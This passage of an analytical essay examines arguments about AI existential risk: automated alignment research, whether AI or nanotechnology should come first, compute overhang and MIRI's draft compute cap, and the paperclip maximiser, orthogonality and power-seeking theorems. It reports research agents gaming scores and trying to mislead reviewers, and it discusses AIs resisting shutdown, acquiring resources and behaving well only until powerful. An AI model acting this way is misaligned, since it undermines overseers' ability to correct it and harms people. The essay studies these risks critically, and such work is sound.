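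These results count heavily against the third premise as Yudkowsky stated it. In the same section of the 2008 chapter, he accepted that making humans more intelligent would make Friendly AI easier. Computing power can now provide something like extra researchers, so by his own reasoning it should make Friendly AI easier too. The results also cast some doubt on the second premise, because nobody needed a deep theory of deception to reduce it. The agents tried things until something worked, which is roughly how companies had built the models. They did depend on what people had already learned, since in a single trial on flattery, leaving out the survey of published research cut the result from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent of the gap.

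But the agents succeeded on problems for which people had already written good tests. Chen and colleagues first published the work as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the later title is more accurate because it adds "well-characterized". When agents worked towards only one test, their improvements did not carry over to other tests. Agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by re-running the same method in the hope of a lucky score, though in eight cases the agent tried to mislead its reviewer. Chen and colleagues did not report any methods from these attempts, but they point out that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

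How easily people can measure a result may matter more than whether it concerns capability or safety. Computing power helps with anything that a program can score quickly, which includes much of what makes an AI useful but less of what makes it safe. Pachocki says that current methods improve easily measured abilities faster than others, and Chen and colleagues worry that safety will progress more slowly than capability for this reason. Some failures might appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days. If each trial took three days instead of half an hour, five agents would need three months to make the same 150 attempts.

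More chips would shorten those three months, since many trials could run at once, but they would not help with a failure that nobody has thought to test for. It is also unclear how to test for the failure that Yudkowsky and Soares fear most, in which an AI behaves well only until it is powerful enough to misbehave. Researchers can safely test an AI only before it has that power.

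## Whether AI or nanotechnology should come first

If computing power makes AI easier to build but does less to make it safe, it matters which inventions people make first. Debates about a dangerous technology tend to focus on whether to allow or ban it. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky suggested asking instead how much anyone can speed up or slow down a technology, and which technologies we would like to have before others. Bostrom calls this approach *differential technological development*.

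Yudkowsky preferred speeding up good technologies because it takes the fewest people, just one group with enough money. To slow down a dangerous technology, most of the people who might work on it have to cooperate. Stopping it permanently tends to require everyone, because a single defector can build it anyway, and he thought that getting everyone to agree was usually impossible.

### The case for AI first

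Yudkowsky argued that the right order depends on whether each technology would help people deal with the other, and has little to do with which is more dangerous. He thought a Friendly AI would help with almost any problem, whereas nanocomputers would only make an unsafe AI easier to build. Bostrom had argued in 2002 that superintelligence would speed up work on nanotechnology, and so shorten the dangerous period between the first harmful self-copying machines and adequate defences against them. He thought that developing nanotechnology first would do little to reduce the risks of superintelligence.

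Suppose that people will eventually have to face both technologies, and that a Friendly AI would take care of nanotechnology. If AI comes first, their chance of survival is q, the chance that the AI is Friendly. If nanotechnology comes first, they have to survive it, with probability n, and then face AI anyway, so their chance is n × q. This is lower than q unless they are certain to survive nanotechnology. For example, with a hypothetical 90 per cent chance of surviving nanotechnology and a 10 per cent chance that the AI is Friendly, the chance of survival is 10 per cent if AI comes first and 9 per cent if nanotechnology does, even though AI is far more dangerous.

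But this assumes that q is the same in both orders. If the extra years before AI let safety researchers raise q from 10 to 12 per cent, starting with nanotechnology would give 10.8 per cent and be the better choice. The case for AI first therefore depends heavily on the claim that waiting does not make AI safer.

### A product of three probabilities

In his 2001 message to the Extropians list, Yudkowsky was more pessimistic about nanotechnology. He expected it to end in war because weapons had outrun defences since the invention of the ballistic missile, and nanotechnology would remove whatever had kept nuclear war from happening. He therefore took the chance of surviving nanotechnology without AI to be zero, and wrote that humanity's chance of survival was the product of three probabilities:

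P(survival) = P(AI comes first) × P(Friendly AI is possible) × P(the first group to build AI makes it Friendly)

The last two factors together are q. Multiplying by P(AI comes first) gives a reason to hurry, since any increase in that factor increases the whole product. If nanotechnology might be survivable after all, we have to add a second term:

P(survival) = p × q + (1 − p) × s

Here p is the chance that AI comes first, and s is the chance of surviving both technologies if nanotechnology comes first. All values in the table are invented. Hurrying AI is assumed to raise p from 50 to 80 per cent and change nothing else.

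| Chance that the first AI is Friendly (q) | Chance of survival if nanotechnology comes first (s) | Survival without hurrying | Survival with hurrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 30% | 48% |
| 5% | 0% | 2.5% | 4% |
| 60% | 30% | 45% | 54% |
| 5% | 30% | 17.5% | 10% |

Hurrying helps whenever q is greater than s. In 2001 Yudkowsky was confident about Friendly AI and put s at zero, so his position resembled the first row. In the last row, safe AI is unlikely and nanotechnology is survivable, so hurrying leads to more deaths.

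The 30 per cent in that row is rather optimistic, because people who survive nanotechnology still have to face AI. It could come from a 60 per cent chance of surviving nanotechnology and a 50 per cent chance that the later AI is Friendly. The extra years would then have to raise the chance of a Friendly AI from 5 to 50 per cent, unless people found a way never to build AI. Yudkowsky did not believe in that possibility, because he thought some later generation would face the same problem.

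Hurrying might also make the builders careless. In the first row, if hurrying reduced the chance of a Friendly AI from 60 per cent to below 37.5 per cent, it would do more harm than good, even if nanotechnology were certain to kill everyone. When q is very small, raising it helps more than hurrying. In the second row, for example, hurrying multiplies the chance of survival by 1.6, while raising q from 5 to 10 per cent would double it.

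### The war that did not come

In March 1999 Yudkowsky was in a hurry to build AI because he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, and possibly as early as 2003. He gave humanity at most a 30 per cent chance of surviving. He thought the most realistic date for a self-improving AI was 2020, but hoped that his own AI project, Elisson, might be ready by 2006. Den Otter, the list member who answered him, concluded that people needed a space vehicle to escape the danger.

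People who feared nanotechnology mostly feared its use in weapons. In *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, an exchange on the same list that August, one contributor thought that people could trick or avoid mindless goo more easily than a superintelligence. Another replied that the worry was about deliberately developed weapons, and that people always use technologies with military potential. *The Plan to Singularity*, a plan for building a self-improving AI, set a target of 2010, and preferably 2005, as the probable deadline for beating more destructive technologies.

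Those dates have passed without a nanotechnology war, and the nanotechnology needed to fight one has not been developed. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* cites the 1999 forecast, among others, in arguing that people should not defer to Yudkowsky about AI, because he habitually makes dramatic predictions with too much confidence. Its author admits to having picked the worst examples, and Yudkowsky was only about twenty at the time. The forecast is weak evidence about whether he is right about AI today, but it matters a lot for the argument about which technology should come first, because the 2001 case for hurrying depended on nanotechnology being both deadly and close. If he had built an AI by 2006, he would have given up decades of safety research to avoid a nanotechnology war that was not about to happen.

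In 2001 Yudkowsky called AI "much less risky than nanotechnology", but his view of AI later changed even more than his view of nanotechnology. According to *On Deference*, he recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50 per cent by the early 2010s, and by 2022 he was publicly treating doom as practically certain.

The AI researcher Goertzel knew Yudkowsky in the early years. In *Superintelligence*, a long review of Bostrom's book of that name, Goertzel (2015) describes some of the reasons Yudkowsky became more cautious. Yudkowsky came to see how hard it was to say what "friendly to humans" means, and to make an AI keep friendly goals while it rewrote itself. He also became more impressed by people's ability to fool themselves. Goertzel relates Yudkowsky's own account of the moment when he felt that his work could kill everybody, as he would feel it if he held a gun to someone's head. After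 that, Yudkowsky put caution first.

Yudkowsky did not immediately give up on building an AI. According to *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he founded, still planned around 2013 to build a Friendly AI that would change the world, and it dropped the plan mainly because of new evidence that the technical problem was hard. A commenter on the same post says that Yudkowsky did not yet accept the risk from AI in 2000. That would be slightly too strong a description of his view in January 2001, when his formula included a factor for failing to make the AI Friendly. By then he had seen the danger but believed he could handle it.

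Yudkowsky later disavowed what he wrote before 2003. However, *On Deference* points out that when he describes his early mistakes, he discusses underrating the difficulty of making AI safe, but not his failed predictions about nanotechnology. He could drop those predictions and still hold that AI should come first, because in 2008 he did not claim that AI was the safer technology, only that Friendly AI would help with nanotechnology and that nanotechnology would not help with Friendly AI.

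### What nanotechnology would do to the risk from AI

Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, examined that second claim as part of a wider question, which was whether society should pay for research on molecular nanotechnology at all. They split its value into a sum:

V = G + ε + M + Σ + A + S + X

The terms stand for general wealth, the environment, military affairs, other surveillance, AI, space travel and anything they had overlooked. They tried to judge whether each term was positive or negative and which were largest, without putting numbers on any of them.

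They judged A, the effect on AI, to be probably negative. They were worried about *takeoff*, the period of recursive self-improvement that turns a simple AI into a superintelligence. People can train the AI to behave well during takeoff, but faster computers would shorten it and leave less time for training. If a takeoff needed 10^25 operations (an invented figure), one of Anissimov's pocket nanocomputers would take about three years, and a hundred would take twelve days. Faster computers would matter less if the AI also had to wait for slow experiments in the real world.

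Umbrello and Baum found one possible benefit. Nanotechnology could make sensors so small and cheap that governments could find any group developing AI and check that it was taking precautions. They also worried about privacy and oppression, and Baum had written earlier that watching AI researchers might do more harm than good. Nanotechnology would also make AI projects easier to hide. The six hundred nanocomputers that could repeat Grok 4's training in three months would use about six kilowatts, as much as a few electric heaters. Inspectors can now look for a data centre that uses a power station's worth of electricity, but they would have to search people's homes to find these nanocomputers.

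They objected that Bostrom's version of the case for AI first, which he repeated in 2014, assumes nanotechnology would do harm unless an AI guided it. They thought it might well do good. Cheap solar panels and machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air could largely solve climate change, and cheap precision weapons might lead nuclear powers to give up their bombs. They weighed these benefits against the danger that small groups could build powerful weapons. They leaned towards thinking nanotechnology would be beneficial overall, but said no definite conclusion was possible.

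Their objection is fair, and it matters to anyone who, like Yudkowsky in 2001, puts the chance of surviving nanotechnology at zero. It is weaker against the 2008 argument, which works even if nanotechnology is fairly safe. Their tally of benefits and risks also can't settle the matter without estimates of how large each one is. If faster takeoff added even a few percentage points to the chance of human extinction, that might outweigh the benefits of a good deal of cheap solar power.

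Goertzel also wanted AI first, for a different reason. Umbrello and Baum quote him as saying that a very fast takeoff is "very unlikely", but becomes more likely as the technologies around AI mature. He therefore wanted people to build general AI as early as possible relative to nanotechnology and 3D printing, so that it would develop while computers and factories were still slow. In his review, he adds that humanity may need help from very capable AIs to survive, and that Bostrom gives this possibility too little attention.

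Goertzel, unlike Yudkowsky, does not think the first AI must be Friendly from the start, because people would have time to correct it. But he is confident about this partly because he thinks an AI that people build and teach is unlikely to end up indifferent to them. Someone who doubts that has less reason to be reassured by a slow takeoff. Goertzel's advice also seems outdated. Companies are developing general AI before nanotechnology, as he wished, but they are doing it on fast computers because silicon has improved so much.

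### Computing overhang

Goertzel's worry is an example of a more general one about a *computing overhang*, which exists when people have much more computing power than their methods can use well. Whoever finds a better method can then apply it to all that hardware at once, and progress jumps.

Yudkowsky described an overhang, without using the word, when he wrote in 2001 that the world already had enough networked computing power to create an AI. Later evidence gives his claim some support. If 300 million computers were online and each did a billion operations a second, together they could have done about 10^25 operations in a year. That is more than twice the roughly 4 × 10^24 used to train DeepSeek-R1, a capable Chinese language model released in 2025. However, nobody in 2001 knew how to train such a model, and the connections between home computers were much too slow for it.

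People who oppose a pause in AI development often argue that it would create an overhang. If governments stopped companies from training larger models for two years but chip factories kept working, companies might end the pause with the hardware for a training run 25 times as large as the last one, assuming the recent fivefold yearly growth continued. If training methods also kept improving threefold a year, the first new model would have about 225 times as much effective computing power as the last one. Researchers would have missed the models in between, which might have shown them what was going wrong while it was still fairly harmless.

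The figure of 25 is probably too high. Companies buy many of their chips to train larger models, and would buy fewer if a pause stopped them from doing so. Some of the past growth also came from longer training runs, and training time cannot be stockpiled during a pause. Even if the full jump happened, the world would reach the larger model no sooner than without a pause, and safety researchers would have had up to two more years. So an overhang makes progress more sudden and wastes some of the time that a pause gains, but it does not by itself make a pause worse than no pause.

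It could do so if people learn more from studying a series of steadily improving models than from having extra time. This argument has some merit, since researchers needed capable models before they could read models' written reasoning or set AI agents to work on safety. But researchers would still have the existing models during a pause in training, and they are far from finished with them. The objection seems to apply most to a short pause that doesn't limit chips or new methods. It applies much less to a longer pause that limits both, though that is harder to enforce.

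AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* relays another common objection, that only careful developers would slow down, so reckless ones would reach advanced AI first. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, accept much of this. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, it would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both stopped but let everyone else continue, they would gain perhaps a couple of years. They conclude that a halt has to cover the whole world.

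### Proposals to cap computing

MIRI's founder advised hurrying in 2001, but in November 2025 the institute published a draft agreement to hold back superintelligence. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the draft at MIRI, want a coalition led by the United States and China to delay superintelligence until it can be made safe, possibly for decades. Under the draft, anyone may train a model with up to 10^22 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers need approval and inspectors monitor the run. Above 10^24, training is illegal. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds a limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which is further training after a model's main run.

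These limits are low. Grok 4 used about five hundred times as much computation as the draft would allow, and DeepSeek-R1 about four times as much. A reader of MIRI's explanation of the thresholds pointed out that the European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP and a Californian law at 10^26. Both laws allow developers to exceed the threshold but impose extra duties on those who do.

MIRI's main reason for setting the limit so low is that nobody knows how much computing it would take to train a superintelligence. Its researchers compare the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right thing to do is brake. They also expect training methods to improve, so that the same amount of computing produces a more capable AI each year. If methods became three times as efficient every year, a training run at the legal limit would match Grok 4 in five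 to six years. The draft therefore restricts research on better training methods as well as the training itself, which also answers part of the worry about an overhang.

Another reader thought 10^20 FLOP might be enough for a superintelligence. One Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do that much computation in about 27 hours. If that is right, no cap of this kind could work, because far too many people own that much hardware.

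Enforcement depends on tracking the chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, so inspectors would know where to start counting. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to move them to a monitored site. MIRI calculates that a hidden group with 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. A real group would probably take longer, because the calculation assumes the chips run at their full theoretical speed the whole time. But MIRI's researchers admit that inspectors probably could not reliably find clusters this small.

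Nanocomputers would defeat this scheme. In raw speed, one of Anissimov's pocket computers would match about a hundred H100s. Running on ten watts, it would pass the monitoring threshold in just over a day and the legal limit in less than four months. Governments can consider capping computing today largely because nanotechnology did not come first, so AI still needs large buildings full of chips from very few factories. The draft is meant to keep things that way. The research it restricts includes more efficient AI chips and new ways of making them, which would presumably cover nanocomputers.

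The draft has serious drawbacks, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, and governments might abuse the inspection powers. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought that halting a technology tended to require unanimous agreement, which was impossible to get. Under the draft, members could coerce a country that refused by imposing sanctions and, as a last resort, attacking the places where a superintelligence was under development. This might hold back a defector, but it could also start a war between nuclear powers if the defector had nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally.

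Another draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and they present it as an illustration because they are not policymakers. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* would have states regulate AI above a "Danger Threshold" and ban it above a "Moratorium Threshold". None of these drafts is in force. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist, and in May 2026 MIRI still did not expect governments to adopt it in one step. MIRI suggested that the United States and China begin by jointly promising not to use AI for things like cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and by tracking the chips within their own borders.

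## The indifference argument, premise by premise

Capping the world's computing would be hard to justify unless a superintelligence would probably do great harm. The best-known reason to expect harm is the line about atoms in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, which describes an AI that has no feelings towards people but could put the matter in their bodies to other uses. The AI in the chapter already has molecular nanotechnology and can rearrange the solar system unopposed, but people usually quote the line alone, as if it described any AI with the wrong goals.

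The idea predates the sentence, having appeared in a March 1999 thread about Yudkowsky's AI plans on the Extropians' list. Billy Brown wrote that he could not see a superintelligence worrying about "something as prosaic as its supply of atoms". Bostrom asked why not, and argued that if the AI were even slightly better off with our atoms, we could all be dead unless people had made sure it was ethical. Brown answered that moving matter would seem agonisingly slow to a mind running 10^12 times faster than ours, since a day would feel like nearly three billion years. He expected the AI to turn a few cubic metres of material into a computer and then leave for somewhere with more useful physics, such as the surface of a neutron star.

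Brown doesn't fully answer Bostrom's point, because a departing AI could leave machines behind to do the slow work. But Brown was right that an AI's lack of concern for people is only part of the argument.

### Five premises

For an AI to kill people because of what they are made of or live on, five things have to be true:

1. Its target gives human beings no weight.
2. More resources would help it reach that target.
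3. People and their habitat are resources of that kind.
4. It can take them.
5. Taking them costs it less than it gains.

We can write the AI's decision as an inequality. Let G be what it would gain from the resources, C the cost of taking them, and W the value it would lose through the harm to people, all measured by its own target. It takes the resources if

G − C > W

For an indifferent AI, W is zero, so any net gain is enough. That is why Bostrom could write "however slightly". If W is above zero, the size of the gain matters.

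In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) prove a version of this. They divide a universe into regions and give an agent a value for the state of each one. The agent is indifferent to a region if it values all the region's possible states equally. If some course of action in such a region yields more resources than it uses, and the extra resources let the agent do better elsewhere than it otherwise could, then every optimal plan takes resources from the region.

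They illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of ones and zeros. The agent can burn a digit, which destroys it and releases one unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip a digit. Its goal is to have as many ones as possible. Suppose people live in a region of 100 digits to which the agent is indifferent, and the other regions contain 1,000 zeros. If the agent leaves the people alone, it has to burn 500 zeros to flip the other 500, and ends up with 500 ones. If it first burns the human region, killing the people, it can use that energy to flip 100 zeros, then burn half of the remaining 900 to flip the rest. It ends up with 550 ones, a gain of 10 per cent.

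An agent that gives some weight to the ones in the human region will still burn any digit there that it values less than half as much as its own, because each unit of energy from that region is worth half a one elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove more generally that a little concern for a region does not protect it if, by the agent's own valuation, the agent gains more by stripping the region than the most it could lose. An agent with more concern burns fewer digits, but it still changes the region to suit its own values, which the people there may not share.

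Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that their theorems are not difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already finds the argument obvious. The theorems are still useful because they show that the conclusion follows from the premises, but the model assumes most of those premises. Its agent has perfect foresight, and nobody in the universe can attack it or switch it off.

### Other ways an AI could kill people

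A malicious AI would have a goal under which human lives are bad. It would spend resources to kill people even where it had nothing else to gain, so they could not escape by living somewhere useless to it. An indifferent AI would stop wherever taking something would use more resources than the thing was worth to it.

People could also die by accident. An AI's factories might poison the air and kill everyone, even if the AI had no use for their bodies or their land. This requires only that the AI be indifferent to people and act on a very large scale, so showing that human atoms are worthless to it doesn't rule out such an accident.

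An AI might also kill people because they could interfere with it, even if it had no use for their atoms. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), from the website of the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, describes a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If the robot expects a roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill him, and nothing in its goal counts against doing so.

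Self-defence and resource use are likely to matter at different times as reasons for an AI to kill people. People pose the greatest threat to an AI while they can still switch it off, but at that stage it may not be able to kill them. Yudkowsky's sentence describes an AI that can rearrange the solar system. People would pose little threat to it, except perhaps by building a rival.

### The paperclip maximiser

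The standard example of an indifferent AI comes from Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He first mentions a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, to show that an AI's goals could be completely arbitrary. Later in the paper, he describes how a well-meaning team might build one by making a big mistake in designing its goals. The AI then starts turning first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

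All five premises hold in this story. The AI values only paperclips, and it can always make more of them with more matter and energy, which people and their planet can supply. Bostrom expected a first superintelligence to develop molecular manufacturing quickly and to have no rivals, so it could take these resources with little difficulty. But he chose a goal with no upper limit, no end date and no regard for anything else, and the result changes if we alter any of these.

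#### A fixed number

Even an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips might not stop after making them. Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that it could use more resources to check that it really had made 32, and then to check again. Each check adds less than the one before, but if nothing else is worth doing, the AI keeps checking.

Suppose the AI already puts its chance of failure at one in a million. Taking all the resources in the solar system could then improve its chance of success by at most one in a million. If taking them carried more than a one-in-a-million risk of a war in which someone destroyed the paperclips, the risk would outweigh the gain, and the AI would do better to leave people alone. The fifth premise would then fail. This protects people only while they can still fight back. If an AI could take everything without risk, it would still gain slightly by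 doing so, and that would be reason enough for an indifferent AI.

A safer design would tell the AI to stop once it was 99 per cent sure of achieving its goal. More resources would then be of no use to it, so the second premise would fail. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares warn that such an AI might reach its threshold by building a second, powerful AI that does maximise.

#### A deadline

An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible by next week has no use for resources that it can't take and process in time. The fourth premise, that the AI can take the resources, fails in this case. At the doubling rate Drexler hoped for, a single assembler would take a week to become a kilogram of machinery, so the deadline would be close before the AI had enough to do much harm. Another four and a half days of doubling would bring the machinery to the combined weight of all human bodies, about 4 × 10^11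 kilograms. A one-week deadline would therefore protect people, but a two-week deadline might not if machines could ever copy themselves that fast outdoors.

Bostrom argues that discounting the future does not by itself give an AI a date at which to stop expanding. Suppose an AI values everything half as much for each year it has to wait, and that it can spend one unit of resources in year ten to get three in year eleven. Seen from today, both are worth very little, but the three units are still worth one and a half times as much as the one. An AI would turn down this trade only if it were so impatient that tripling its resources was not worth a year's wait, and it would then turn down the same trade every year.

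#### A small weight on people

Finally, suppose the AI also values each human life as much as 10,000 paperclips, which makes the first premise false. If a body would make only 1,000 paperclips, the AI has no reason to use it. But if each person's share of the farmland would make a million paperclips, the AI may take the land, and people will starve. The outcome depends on the sizes of G and W, not just on whether the AI cares at all.

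The table also includes the goal of using as few resources as possible, which LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions as an unusual exception.

| The AI's target | Premise that fails | When people are still in danger |
|---|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible | None | Always, if the AI is powerful enough |
| Exactly 32 paperclips | Taking resources costs less than it gains | If it can take them without risk |
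| As many as possible by a deadline | It can take the resources | If the deadline leaves enough time |
| Paperclips, with a small weight on people | Its target gives people no weight | If it gains more than it loses by harming them |
| Using as few resources as possible | More resources help it | If it wants people to use few as well |

### Would a powerful AI care about people?

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. An AI could have any degree of this skill and still have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. The thesis is his reply to the many people who expect a very intelligent AI to know better than to destroy a planet for paperclips.

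Bostrom draws some support from the philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, an AI could learn every fact about ethics and have no motivation to act on them. But the thesis doesn't depend on Hume. Even if some moral beliefs do motivate whoever holds them, an AI might have a stronger desire that outweighs them, or might be extremely intelligent without ever forming them.

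Bostrom also borrows a character from Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain as most people do, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Even if he is irrational, he could be excellent at planning, which is all that Bostrom means by intelligence.

When Yudkowsky asked Caplan which step he denied, Yudkowsky's statement of orthogonality included the claim that "moral internalism is false". Moral internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an action to be right must have some motivation to do it. The parts of the statement differ in meaning, although Caplan assumed they were roughly equivalent. Yudkowsky also asked Caplan to accept more than was necessary, because Bostrom's version of the thesis could be true even if moral internalism is true.

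#### From possible to likely

Bostrom's modest version of the orthogonality thesis is hard to deny, but it establishes only that an indifferent superintelligence is possible. The first premise is about the AI someone actually builds. Bostrom acknowledges this gap in a footnote, where he writes that the thesis leaves open how easy it would be to give an AI any particular goal.

He tries to fill the gap by suggesting that an AI that values only the digits of pi is probably easier to build than one with human values. This was reasonable in 2012, when many people imagined programmers writing an AI's goal by hand. Companies now train AI on human writing, and there is no obvious way to make a capable model care only about pi. Trained models may still end up with strange goals, but the ease of defining pi is no longer much reason to expect them.

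Yudkowsky and colleagues gave a different reason in 2010. An evolutionary process selects AIs for copying themselves, so the survivors would prefer to spend resources on copying rather than on supporting people. This is a good reason to expect indifference from an AI bred in a nanocomputer, as Anissimov imagined, if the breeding rewarded copying. It applies much less to neural networks, because their training does not reward them for copying themselves.

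#### Two kinds of intelligence

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raised a different problem in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality*, a 2021 paper in the journal *Ratio*. They argue that the case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that an AI could outwit all of humanity requires general intelligence, the whole range of abilities that makes people powerful. But the claim that it could still want something silly requires purely instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. People with general intelligence can also think about whether their goals are worth having. A superintelligence that could do this might give up a goal like making paperclips, and Müller and Cannon doubt that an AI without this ability would be intelligent enough to take over.

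A defender can reply that thinking about a goal is different from giving it up. An AI could understand every argument against making paperclips, predict exactly how philosophers would respond to each one, and still choose the actions that lead to the most paperclips. Similarly, con artists often understand their victims' feelings well and deceive them anyway.

This reply seems partly right, since understanding ethics need not make anyone ethical. But Müller and Cannon are right that nobody has shown which abilities a superintelligence would need, or whether those abilities would leave its goals unchanged. An AI that reconsidered its goals could end up kinder or less kind than its makers intended, so their objection suggests that the AI's behaviour is harder to predict, but it gives little reason to think people would be safe.

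### Would it want more resources?

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design would show certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". In his *AGI-08 Talk* on the paper, Omohundro (2009) returned to the example of a chess robot. He said it would try to improve itself, protect its goal, resist being turned off, break into other machines and steal resources, much like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". He listed the basic resources as space, time, matter and free energy, which is energy that can do useful work. Having more of these helps with almost any goal, and the goal of playing chess gives the robot no reason to care whom it hurts to get them.

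Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) argues that if your goal is to play good chess, and more resources would help you play better, then you should try to get more. This is nearly a truism, but it leaves open how much the extra resources would help and what it would take to get them.

Bostrom turned these ideas into the *instrumental convergence thesis*. According to the thesis, some means would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists survival, keeping the same goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and an agent can pursue a means without feeling one, as most people do when they file their tax returns to stay out of trouble.

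He also argues that even an AI with modest interests could use a lot of matter. If it cared only about one small patch of ground, it could still use the rest of the galaxy to compute the best arrangement for the patch and to defend it. He allows that expansion may not be worthwhile for an AI that lacks the technology to collect resources easily, or that has to compete with others as powerful as itself, but he wrote mainly about a superintelligence with no serious rivals.

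In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author dispute another item on his list, arguing that a rational agent need not preserve its goals. If they are right, an AI might drop its paperclip goal without making a mistake. This would weaken the indifference argument only if the AI dropped the goal before it took the resources. Their conclusion would also undermine Bostrom's reassurance, in the paper that introduced the paperclip maximiser, that a friendly superintelligence would want to stay friendly.

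#### What Turner and colleagues proved

Some critics thought this merely projected human ambition onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to settle the matter mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019; conference version 2021).

They used a standard model of decisions called a *Markov decision process*. It has a finite number of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for being in each state. An *optimal policy* is a rule for choosing actions that collects the most reward over time. They defined the *power* of a state, roughly, as the reward an optimal agent could collect after leaving it, averaged over many possible reward functions.

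In a simple example, a robot at a fork can go left and switch off forever, or go right into a hall, from which it can enter any of three rooms and stay there. Each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. The power of being switched off is 1/2, the average of one random number. The power of standing in the hall is 3/4, the average of the highest of three. A patient robot cares mainly about where it ends up, so it should switch off only if that has the highest reward of the four final states, which happens a quarter of the time.

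The result does not depend on that particular lottery. If a set of rewards makes switching off the best choice, swapping the reward for "off" with the reward for each of the three rooms in turn gives three new sets, all of which make going right best. So more ways of assigning the rewards favour staying on than switching off. Turner and colleagues proved a similar result for every environment with the right kind of symmetry, including many where someone can shut down or destroy the agent. In these environments, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions.

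This is a real result, and it answers the charge that only a human-like ego would make a machine resist being switched off. But it depends on several assumptions:

- The agent is optimal, and sees exactly what state it is in.
- It looks far enough ahead. A robot that cares only about its next step has no bias either way, since "off" and the hall are equally likely to have the higher reward.
- "Most" counts possible reward functions, not the ones engineers are likely to choose. If they reward the robot for switching off, it will switch off.

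Turner and Tadepalli later dropped the assumption of optimality in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They showed that many imperfect decision-makers also tend to seek power, if changing their target can redirect them to different outcomes. Turner has since called the focus on optimal policies a misleading way to think about making AI safe.

Showing that an AI would keep its options open also falls well short of showing that it would use people as raw material. The robot at the fork is alone, so it takes nothing from anyone. In the real world, killing everyone would close off every future that has people in it. The theorem would point to extinction only if the resources an AI gained opened up more futures than the killing closed off, and nobody has worked out whether this holds for the actual planet.

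#### Useful, but useful enough?

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the thesis on an imaginary superintelligence called Sia. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft of his paper, he assumes we know nothing about what Sia wants. She might want to calculate digits of pi or put the Nike symbol on the face of the moon. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he supposes that her desires are drawn at random and looks for choices she would still tend to make.

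Gallow found that Sia tends to leave less to chance, to preserve her desires, and to prefer choices that give her more choices later. To illustrate the first bias, suppose she can choose outcome A, outcome B, or a coin toss between C and D, and values each outcome at a random number between 0 and 1. The coin toss is worth the average of two numbers, so it is less likely to be the highest of the three. It is her best option about 29 per cent of the time, compared with about 35 per cent each for A and B. Gallow found no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, including resources, and concluded that the biases support Bostrom's fears only weakly at best.

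One reply is that resources usually give an agent more choices later, so Sia's preference for choices should restore some preference for resources. Another is that companies train AI to write software, run businesses and do research, rather than giving it random goals. More computers and money help with all of these tasks, so these AIs may well want resources more than Sia does. But the second reply also weakens the case for indifference, because goals that people choose are more likely than random ones to give some weight to people.

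*Investigating the Role of Agency in AI X-Risk* follows Gallow in separating two claims that Bostrom's definition combines. One is that power is useful for many goals, and the other is that superintelligent agents will therefore pursue it. A large fortune would help most people get what they want, but few devote their lives to making one, because they would have to give up too much else that they care about.

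In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin objects that Bostrom never explains what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. On one common account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than some alternative would. Buying a lottery ticket then promotes the goal of getting rich if the alternative is doing nothing, but not if it is accepting a well-paid job. Sharadin considers this account and one based on how well an action fits a goal, and argues that neither supports the frightening conclusion.

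The natural reply is that an optimiser does not need the concept, because it can compare all its options and pick the one with the highest expected value without a separate baseline. This seems to justify the AI's reasoning, but not the short version of the argument, which relies only on the claim that resources promote almost any goal. Defenders of the argument must also show that taking resources from people would beat every alternative, including getting resources elsewhere or trading for them.

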